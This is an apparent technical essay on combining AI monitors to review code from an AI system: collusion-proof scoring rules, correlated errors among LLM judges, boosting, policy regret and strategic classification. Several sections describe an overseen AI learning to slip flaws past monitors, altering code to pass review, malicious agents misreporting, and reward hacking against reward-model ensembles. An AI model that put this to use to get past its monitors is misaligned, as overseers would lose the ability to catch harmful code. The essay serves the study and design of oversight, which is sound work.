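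The second version doesn't stop groups from coordinating their misreports. If the monitors that believe 20% and 80% share a panel with one that reports 50%, and all three bet the same amount, the pair can still raise its combined payout by agreeing to report 50%. The pair gains 0.135 per unit that each of them bets, whatever the outcome.

The company can prevent collusion between two forecasters by paying each one its own score minus the other's. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the total payment is then always zero, and neither forecaster can influence the amount subtracted from its score. The same idea fails for ten monitors because two of them can still profit at the expense of the other eight, even though a fixed total stops all ten from profiting together.

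Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) prove in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* that a strictly proper reward rule can rule out riskless profits for groups of every size. An earlier partial solution allowed only reports between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, which would be a serious restriction for code review, where most honest reports would be below 1%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) gives two mechanisms that also prevent profits that colluders expect but aren't guaranteed. Both rely on random draws, and whether a rule without randomness can do the same is an open question.

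These mechanisms set rewards for a single event, so they don't give a regret bound for weights that build up over 10,000 changes. If a company knows which monitors might coordinate, it can more simply ask all the monitors from one vendor for a single joint report and give them a single weight. Under a proper scoring rule, the vendor then does best by reporting its honest overall estimate.

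## Shared errors among AI judges

Low regret means that the company does almost as well as its comparator, which helps only if the comparator is good. Premise 3 is that some monitor on the panel, or some fixed combination of monitors, has a low loss. The usual reason to expect this is that a large panel makes up for the weaknesses of its members, an idea that goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

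### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group choosing between two options by majority vote. If the voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If nine independent judges are each right 68% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time. With 99 such judges, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

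Independence means that once the right answer is fixed, a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove, from premises they consider more defensible, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

Suppose 80% of code changes are ordinary and the rest are deceptive, and each monitor is right on 90% of the ordinary changes but only 10% of the deceptive ones. A single monitor is then right on 74% of all changes. A very large panel is right on almost every ordinary change and wrong on almost every deceptive one, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

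*Jury Theorems*, a later review by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), argues that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence. The example shows one form of this tension. The monitors' errors may be independent among the deceptive changes alone, where each monitor is usually wrong, but they are not independent across all changes, where each monitor is usually right.

### The effective number of votes

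A formula from survey sampling measures how much a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same cases. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average error of $k$ judges has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$. The average of $n$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*,

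$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.4, ten judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and no panel can exceed 2.5.

The formula describes how much an average fluctuates, but to work out how often a majority is right, we also need to know how errors cluster. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, uses a simple model in which some cases are harder than others, every judge has the same chance of being right on a given case, and errors are otherwise independent.

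In an earlier example, ten independent monitors each caught 80% of harmful changes, and a six-vote majority caught 97%. In Liu's model with a correlation of 0.4, the majority catches 82%, barely more than one monitor alone. In that model, 1.8% of harmful changes get past all ten monitors, compared with about one in ten million if the monitors' errors were independent.

### Nine judges and thirty-two judges

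*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations, and in RewardBench, which of two AI responses is better. For the first three datasets, 100 people had answered each item, and Kohli treated the most common answer as correct.

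On MNLI, the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The second-to-last column comes from applying the earlier regret bounds to the best judge's record, assuming an audit of every item and the best learning rate. The last column is Kohli's estimate for independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

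| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Hedge's guaranteed expected accuracy | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 99.5 |

Kohli also tried to improve on the majority by weighting the votes. One method used the answer key to weight each judge by its accuracy, and another estimated the judges' reliability from their votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority and independent voting. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

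Kohli's conclusion that the bottleneck is the judges' correlation, not the aggregation method, is too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also an aggregation method. According to the table, that would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weighting by accuracy fails because the weights are almost equal. On MNLI, the most accurate judge's vote counts for only about 11% more than the least accurate judge's. Hedge can shift nearly all the weight to one judge, so on three of the four tests its guarantee is better than the majority vote's actual accuracy.

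Some of the shared errors may reflect human disagreement about the right answer, since Kohli deliberately included many contested items. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has clear-cut answers.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs of judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

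#### A larger and newer panel

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. These judges also answered 1,000 items from each of the three language datasets. The panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly less than Kohli's nine judges on each dataset.

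Li and colleagues compared the panel's vote shares with those of the 100 people. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% another, a perfect panel would split the same way. By this measure, the 32 judges did about as well as a random sample of 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a separate test about toxic comments, a different panel of 32 models was equivalent to 1.5 people.

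This comparison suits a company that wants to know how divided people are. It is less relevant to a company that needs a verdict, because a panel whose members always choose the most common human answer would have perfect accuracy but the wrong vote shares.

Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate individual judges don't make the best panel. They checked every possible panel of five and of seven judges on all four datasets, and in each case some panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of top judges. Swapping one or two of the top judges for judges ranked 15th or lower was enough to raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and make the panel's errors much more varied. These gains may be partly luck, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items.

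Hedge can search for such a panel without seeing the answers in advance, but its regret bound is larger because there are more panels than monitors. With 32 monitors and 10,000 audited changes, the bound is 132 mistakes against the best monitor and 247 against the best of the 201,376 five-member panels. Searching over panels therefore improves the guarantee only if the best panel's accuracy exceeds the best monitor's by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

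### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared errors. It covers 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On HuggingFace the figures were 42% and 13%.

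Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer keys might explain part of the agreement among accurate models, because two models that both give the true answer would then count as making the same error. One pair with no publicly known connection still gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, which suggests that a company can't always tell from models' names which ones are related.

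AI forecasters' errors are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Earlier research on human crowds typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

Shared errors also affect audits done by an AI. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It also marked stronger models' correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. An AI auditor with the same blind spots as most of the monitors would therefore make the systematic errors discussed earlier, which do far more damage than random ones.

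#### When somebody is always right

Counting how often at least one member is right can make a panel look much better than it is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3% and the best model on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

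The 98.4% figure doesn't support premise 3, because the comparator is fixed and reaching 98.4% would require switching between models from question to question. An aggregator could do this only if the question or the models' answers indicated which model to trust.

### A market made of copies

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested whether a market could get more out of such a panel. Their traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and the market maker used Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule. For each question from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the copies chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. They traded in turn for three rounds, each seeing the current price. A copy bet only if its stated confidence exceeded the price of its chosen answer, and it bet more when the difference was larger. Each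 started with \$100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions, so successful traders gained influence.

The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies changed almost nothing:

| Number of copies | Market accuracy | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a market | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
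| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, so it is unclear whether the market helped or hurt. One reason may be that the copies nearly always reported 90% to 100% confidence, which made the size of a bet a poor guide to whether the trader was right.

#### The effect of preference training

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to *preference training*, in which developers train a model to favour the kinds of answers that raters prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. In another pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the starting model was right only 54% of the time, so much of its behaviour may have been random.

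This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but it doesn't establish that the training has the same effect across different models. The higher correlation isn't necessarily harmful, because a model that answers more consistently leaves less for voting to correct. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78% in the same step.

#### Mixing models and assigning roles

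The correlation between models from four different families was 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. Begin and colleagues calculate that ten agents with the lower correlation are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, assuming every pair comes from different families. With five copies each of Llama and Qwen, nearly half the pairs are copies of the same model, and the same calculation gives about 1.9.

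A cheaper option is to give the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert. This lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The market's accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, a difference within the margin of error. Making the copies' answers more random lowered the correlation by about as much but seemed to reduce accuracy.

#### Markets and debate with malicious agents

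The researchers also told some agents to work out the right answer and then bet against it. They compared the market with a debate in which agents read each other's arguments before answering again.

| Malicious agents out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate was more accurate than the market when most agents were honest, but its accuracy fell sharply when most were malicious. The market's accuracy fell less, though it never reached the 70.2% that a single honest agent achieved. So a company would need to know roughly how many of its overseers are malicious to choose between the two.

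In another test, malicious agents skipped a bet whenever the right answer already had a price above 65%. With nine malicious agents, this raised accuracy from 58% to 75%. Begin and colleagues imposed the skipping rule themselves, though they describe the result as the market deterring attackers, because moving a price that already strongly favors one answer is expensive. An attacker that prioritizes letting harmful code through over its winnings would have no reason to follow the rule.

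### Panels that do help

Other experiments have found clear benefits from combining models. An early study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better across six datasets than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. As Kohli points out, a panel can beat a typical judge and still lose to its best member. A company that doesn't yet know which member is best may reasonably start with a vote.

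Liu had four models from different families solve problems independently, and used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions written by one model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this method chose a correct solution for 57% of the problems, which was every problem where at least one of the 12 was correct. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 solutions was correct for only 37%. On 674 olympiad problems, the method raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%. It also did at least as well as four verifiers that other researchers had trained to score solutions.

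The errors of Liu's models were at least as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. The correlation was 0.47 between model families and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. The jury probably still worked because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. Models that fail on the same problem usually give different wrong answers, so a correct answer can win with only two votes out of four. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on the 2024 AIME problems, but they did on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

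A monitor that must pass or block a change can give only one wrong verdict, so monitors that are wrong about the same change always agree. The company could make agreement more informative by asking each monitor for the exact vulnerability and its location, since two monitors that independently report the same flaw provide stronger evidence than two votes to block. This wouldn't help with flaws they all overlook, because every monitor would give the same answer, "no vulnerability found".

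#### Combining weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for panels. Its system, Weaver, combines 33 verifiers to choose one of 100 responses from Llama 3.3 70B to each question. Some of the verifiers are language models prompted to act as judges, and the others are reward models, which are trained to score answers.

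Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agree. If their errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, two verifiers that agree more often than chance must both give verdicts that depend partly on the right answer. Weaver can then calculate each verifier's accuracy from the agreement rates of all the pairs. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often responses are right. It also discards the least reliable verifiers.

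Weaver chose a correct response 87.7% of the time, averaged over four tests. The most common answer was right 72.2% of the time, and an unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models was right 69.1% of the time. More importantly, adding verifiers raised accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best single verifier, even though the researchers had used the answer key to identify that verifier.

In this example, the combination did beat its best member. The verifiers varied more than Kohli's panel, with success rates up to 37.5 points apart, so weighting could help more. But the gains shrank as the panel grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Their method of estimating reliability also depends on the verifiers making independent errors. If most of them made the same mistake, their agreement would look like evidence of accuracy. Audits avoid this problem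 if the auditor can recognize the error.

Results on code are less encouraging. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) compared 24 AI monitors and found that panels helped less as their members improved, and that choosing members for low correlation never beat using the best monitor alone.

#### Monitors with different information

Judges that see the same evidence may fail on the same cases because they all lack the same necessary information. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that monitors that saw only a model's final answers detected far less than monitors that could also read its reasoning.

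This favours giving monitors more information, but not necessarily dividing it among them. In the wagering experiment by Luo and colleagues, the group of four copies did slightly worse than the one copy that had the relevant abstract. Dividing information makes more sense when no single monitor can use all of it, for example when one reads the code, another runs it and a third checks the history of the account that submitted it.

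### What shared errors do to regret

Shared errors cancel out of regret, so they don't weaken the regret theorem, but they do raise the comparator's loss. Suppose the best monitor errs on 500 changes and the other nine err on the same 500 plus some of their own. Every committee of these monitors also errs on those 500, so no way of weighting the votes can do better than the best monitor. Hedge will make at most 107 more mistakes than that monitor.

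Suppose that three monitors each err on a different third of the changes. Each is right 67% of the time, but when one is wrong the other two are right, so their majority vote is always correct. If the company runs Hedge over all seven committees that three monitors can form, one of its experts, the committee of all three, never errs. With a high learning rate, the company expects about two mistakes in total, since $\ln7\approx1.9$. Running Hedge over the three monitors alone would guarantee only an accuracy close to 67%.

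### When weak overseers can make a strong one

The three monitors in this example are weak but complementary. *Boosting*, a method that builds an accurate predictor out of many inaccurate ones, gives this phrase an exact meaning. Beygelzimer, Kale and Luo (2015), in *Optimal and Adaptive Algorithms for Online Boosting*, extend it to cases that arrive one at a time and that an adversary may choose. They define a *weak online learner* as one whose mistakes satisfy, with high probability,

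$$\text{mistakes in }T\text{ cases}\le\left(\tfrac12-\gamma\right)T+S$$

for every sequence of cases. The *edge* $\gamma$ is how much better it does than a coin flip, and the constant $S$ allows for extra mistakes while it is still learning.

The algorithm reaches any target error rate $\varepsilon$ by combining about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ copies of such a learner. With an edge $\gamma$ of 0.1, a learner may be wrong 40% of the time, and about 460 copies are enough to bring the error rate down to 1%, ignoring a constant factor.

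This seems to contradict everything above about copies, but the condition has to hold for *every* sequence, including one made up only of the cases that the other copies get wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues derive it from a property called *richness*. For a panel of monitors, richness means that for any collection $U$ of cases, with repeats allowed, some monitor $h$ satisfies

$$\text{mistakes of }h\text{ on }U\le\left(\tfrac12-\gamma\right)|U|.$$

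Whatever cases an adversary chooses, repeats included, some monitor must be right on clearly more than half of them. By the minimax theorem, this condition is equivalent to the existence of fixed voting weights that put at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ of the total weight on the right verdict in every case. The three complementary monitors satisfy this with equal weights and $\gamma=\tfrac16$.

A single case that every monitor gets wrong violates the condition, because the adversary can choose $U$ to contain only that case. Kohli's panel had 51 such cases among 1,000 MNLI items. High average accuracy isn't enough to meet the condition either. In the running example, a monitor that passes everything is right 99% of the time, but it has no edge on a collection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes.

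#### Training monitors to differ

Boosting makes copies differ by training them on different cases, so it doesn't need copies that already differ. After each case, the algorithm receives the right answer and goes through the copies in order. It is most likely to train a copy on the case when that copy's vote could decide the outcome, given how the earlier copies voted. Later copies are rarely trained on the case if the earlier ones already have a large correct majority, or if so many of them were wrong that the rest are unlikely to catch up. Each copy has one vote in the final decision.

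For the company, this would mean repeatedly retraining its monitors on audited changes that the rest of the panel found difficult. With an edge of 0.1 and a target error rate of 1%, the guarantee requires at least on the order of 10,000 audited changes, again leaving out constants. A second algorithm by Beygelzimer and colleagues can be run without knowing the edge and gives better copies more weight, but its guarantee for the same target requires on the order of 10,000 copies.

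When only 1% of changes are harmful, a monitor that approves every change has an error rate of just 1%, so the company would have to give harmful changes more weight in training or aim for a much lower error rate. Retraining can't make a monitor better than chance at spotting a vulnerability that the underlying model can't recognize. The algorithm also learns only from mistakes that an audit reveals, so if the auditor misses the same vulnerabilities as the monitors, boosting will train every copy to miss them too.

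## When the overseen system adapts to its overseers

Premise 4 is that the AI would have written the same 10,000 code changes whichever monitor the company had followed. This is doubtful for an AI that learns. If its training rewards passing review and a shortcut gets past the monitor in charge, the AI will take that shortcut more often. A different monitor would have let through different shortcuts, so the AI would have written different code.

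### Zero regret at twice the loss

Suppose the company has two monitors, A and B, and each mistake adds 1 to the loss. Monitor A explains every objection in detail, while Monitor B gives only a verdict. The AI sees whatever the monitor in charge has written. It gradually learns to write flaws that neither monitor can detect, and it learns half as many of them from B's verdicts as from A's explanations.

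| | Monitor A's mistakes | Monitor B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| On the changes the AI writes if the company follows A | 200 | 200 |
| On the changes the AI writes if the company follows B | 100 | 100 |

A company that always follows A has a loss of 200. Monitor B also makes 200 mistakes on those changes, so the company's regret is zero. But if the company had always followed B, its loss would have been 100. It can't learn this by running Hedge, because the two monitors have identical records on whatever changes the company sees.

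Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can lower its regret by making the alternatives look worse. If following one monitor leads the AI to write code that all ten monitors misjudge, an aggregator that keeps following that monitor has almost no regret.

### Policy regret

Their alternative is *policy regret*. Let $\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ be the company's loss on change $t$ if it followed monitor $i_1$ on the first change, $i_2$ on the second, and so on. Policy regret is

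$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)\right]-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i,\dots,i).$$

The second sum is what the company would have lost by following monitor $i$ from the start, with the AI reacting to that choice. In the example it is 100, so policy regret is 100. Ordinary regret instead uses $\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_{t-1},i)$, which replaces only the current choice. The two definitions agree if the AI doesn't react.

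No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. With ten monitors, any algorithm has at least a 10% chance of starting with a particular one of them. An AI could write code that all ten monitors misjudge from the second change onwards if the company starts with that monitor, and code they all judge correctly if it starts with any other. The company's expected loss over 10,000 changes is then at least about 1,000, while following any other monitor throughout would have led to zero loss. Ordinary regret is zero, because all ten monitors have the same loss on every change. More audits wouldn't help, since the company chooses its first monitor before any audit takes place.

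#### What limited memory restores

The AI in this proof never forgets the first choice. Arora and colleagues call an opponent *m-memory-bounded* if the loss depends only on the current choice and the $m$ before it. The company can then divide the changes into batches of $\tau$, with $\tau>m$. It follows one monitor throughout each batch and updates its weights only at the end, using the average loss. For the first $m$ changes of a batch, the AI may still be reacting to the previous monitor. After that, it behaves as if the company had always followed the current one. If the underlying algorithm has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, policy regret is at most

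$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer batches waste fewer changes on the transition between monitors, but they also give the company fewer chances to learn.

The company also has only bandit feedback, because the AI writes its code for the monitor in charge, and an audit of that code can't show how the other nine monitors would have done in its place. With the bandit bound that Arora and colleagues use, $\sqrt{7JN\ln N}$ for $J$ batches and $N$ monitors, the bound on policy regret over $T$ changes grows as $T^{2/3}$. For ten monitors, 10,000 changes and an AI that remembers only the previous choice, the best batch length is six and the bound is about 4,800. If the AI remembers ten choices, the bound exceeds the number of changes and so guarantees nothing. With the same memory and a million changes, the bound would be about 222,000, or 22% of the changes.

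An AI that learns from its reviews may have no memory limit, because what it learns early can stay in its weights. The company can impose a limit by regularly restoring an earlier version of the AI. If the company freezes the weights and gives the AI no record of past reviews, the AI has no memory, and ordinary regret is meaningful again.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it reacts over time. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes these limits explicit by requiring that a fixed rule determine the opponent's behaviour from the learner's last $m$ strategies. An AI still in training would violate this requirement, because it would respond to the same monitor with different code in June than in January.

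Even if the opponent has a fixed reaction and a short memory, that isn't enough when the learner has exponentially many strategies, as a company choosing among committees does. Nguyen-Tang and Arora achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies. For the company, this would mean replacing one member of a committee changes the AI's code only slightly.

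### Altering a change so that it passes

*Strategic classification* studies a simpler opponent, which reacts only to the rule currently in force. The standard example is a loan applicant who opens extra credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming any more likely to repay. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) represents the possible alterations as a graph. Here, each point is a version of a code change, and a line joins two versions if the AI can turn one into the other. $\Delta$ is the largest number of versions the AI can reach from any one version.

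The company announces its rule, and the AI alters its change if that is the only way to pass. Altering a change doesn't affect whether it is harmful. The company sees only the version the AI submits. Regret here compares the company with the best monitor on the versions the AI would have submitted to that monitor. This makes the comparison realistic but difficult, because the company doesn't see those versions.

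With ten monitors, one of them perfect, halving normally makes at most three mistakes, but it can make a mistake on every change when the AI adapts to the monitors. Suppose each monitor approves a change only if it includes a particular kind of test, each requires a different kind, and the AI can add only one test. The AI has written a harmless change without tests. If the company used any single monitor, the AI would add the test that monitor requires, and the monitor would correctly approve the change. Under a majority vote, however, no version gets more than one approval, so the AI submits the change without tests and the company wrongly blocks it. Since no monitor would have made this mistake on its own, the company drops none of them, and the same mistake can happen 10,000 times.

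The company could instead count the vote each monitor would cast after the AI had adapted to it. The version without tests then passes unanimously. But the AI can get a harmful change approved by removing the change's test, and the company can't tell from the submitted version which monitor the original would have fooled.

Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by making it easier to pass:

1. The company passes a version if at least a fraction $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the remaining monitors approve it.
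2. If the change proves harmful, the company drops every monitor that approved the submitted version.
3. If it wrongly blocks a harmless change, it drops every monitor that would have blocked both the submitted version and all versions one alteration away.

Each mistake removes at least a fraction $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the panel and never removes the perfect monitor, so the company makes at most $(\Delta+2)\ln N$ mistakes. With a thousand monitors and $\Delta=10$, the bound is 82 mistakes, compared with nine for halving when the AI can't alter anything. With only ten monitors the bound is 27, and the company can do better by following one monitor until it errs and then moving to the next, since it then makes at most nine mistakes.

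Any deterministic rule makes at least $\Delta-1$ mistakes in the worst case. If no monitor is perfect, the rule can make $\Delta$ times as many mistakes as the best monitor. For example, if $\Delta=10$ and the best monitor makes 500 mistakes, the rule can make 5,000.

#### Announcing the random choice

Choosing a monitor at random helps only if the AI learns which one the company drew. In the example with ten kinds of test, an AI that knows only the probabilities has to guess which test to add, so the company wrongly blocks 90% of the AI's harmless changes. If the company names the monitor first, the AI adds the right test and the change passes. The company's expected loss is then the weighted average of the monitors' own losses, as with Hedge.

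*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) reduces the best known regret for this setting from order $T^{3/4}$, with logarithmic factors, to $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same rate as Hedge. It also shows that the new rate requires rules that don't belong to any monitor on the panel.

Their algorithm for a panel with a perfect monitor uses one such rule. On a random fraction $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ of changes, the company announces that it will pass anything. The AI then has no reason to alter its work, so the company sees the original and can score every monitor on it. With ten monitors and 10,000 changes, the company does this about 150 times. On the remaining changes, it follows a monitor chosen at random from those it hasn't dropped. The algorithm keeps the expected number of mistakes to order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. But alterations still add mistakes in long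 runs, even when the company's choices are random. Hutton and colleagues prove that when $T$ is large compared with $\Delta^2$, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to $\Delta$ for every algorithm, even if one monitor is perfect.

Two assumptions are hard to meet in code review. The first is that the company knows every alteration the AI could make, but there are countless ways to rewrite a program. The second is that whether a change is harmful is settled before the company names the monitor. An AI that hears its next change will pass unread could decide to write a harmful one. The company would therefore have to fix what the code does before naming the monitor, and allow only cosmetic alterations afterwards.

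### Training against an ensemble

An AI can adapt far more thoroughly if its developers train it on the overseers' scores. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its score by exploiting errors in a reward model without doing better work. An *ensemble*, or group, of reward models should be harder to exploit if its members make different errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained an ensemble of five smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. In one condition they made 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then optimized a language model against the ensemble, both by choosing the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers and by reinforcement learning.

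They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. When choosing among many answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In that setting, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented reward hacking, but averaging did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced hacking, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

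These results may be too optimistic because the gold model is also learned. If the smaller models learned its mistakes, the experiment would count those mistakes as correct judgments.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training step. Summaries chosen by the first kind of ensemble scored higher than the original model's 90% of the time under a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for a single reward model.

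All members of a reward model ensemble rewarded some of the same tricks. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for better summaries doubled their length and increased copying from the original text, while training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well in borderline cases, but training can push a model's answers far from anything in the preference data, where all the reward models may make the same error.

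### Average, minimum or penalty

Suppose five reward models score three answers, and the penalty is 0.1 times the variance:

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.96 |
| Fools one model | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 19 | 6.2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Fools every model | 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Of the first two answers, averaging picks the bad one, while the other two rules pick the good one. All three rules rank the third answer above both. The penalty may push a model in training toward shared errors, because these can score high without losing anything for disagreement.

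Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. For scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the combined score is

$$-\beta\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the minimum. For normally distributed scores, the underlying formula is exactly the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. So $\beta$ sets how pessimistic the company is about disagreement. But if all the scores equal $r$, the formula gives $r$ whatever $\beta$ is, so changing $\beta$ can't correct a mistake that all the scores share.

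#### How much search an ensemble can withstand

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how far a search can exploit the average score. Suppose an AI generates $K$ answers and submits the one with the highest average score. The variance of the average error, $v$, is one judge's error variance divided by the effective number of votes. If errors are roughly normal, the expected amount by which the score exaggerates the chosen answer's quality is at most

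$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

leaving out any error that is the same for all answers to a question. The table gives this limit in units of one judge's standard deviation.

| Judges | Best of 100 answers | Best of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Ten, error correlation 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited, error correlation 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Ten, independent errors | 1.0 | 1.4 |

When the judges' errors are correlated, using ten judges lowers the limit from 3.0 to 2.1, but searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises it to 2.9. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. The result applies to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the judges' errors remain as well-behaved on the answers it finds. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a model trains against the judges.

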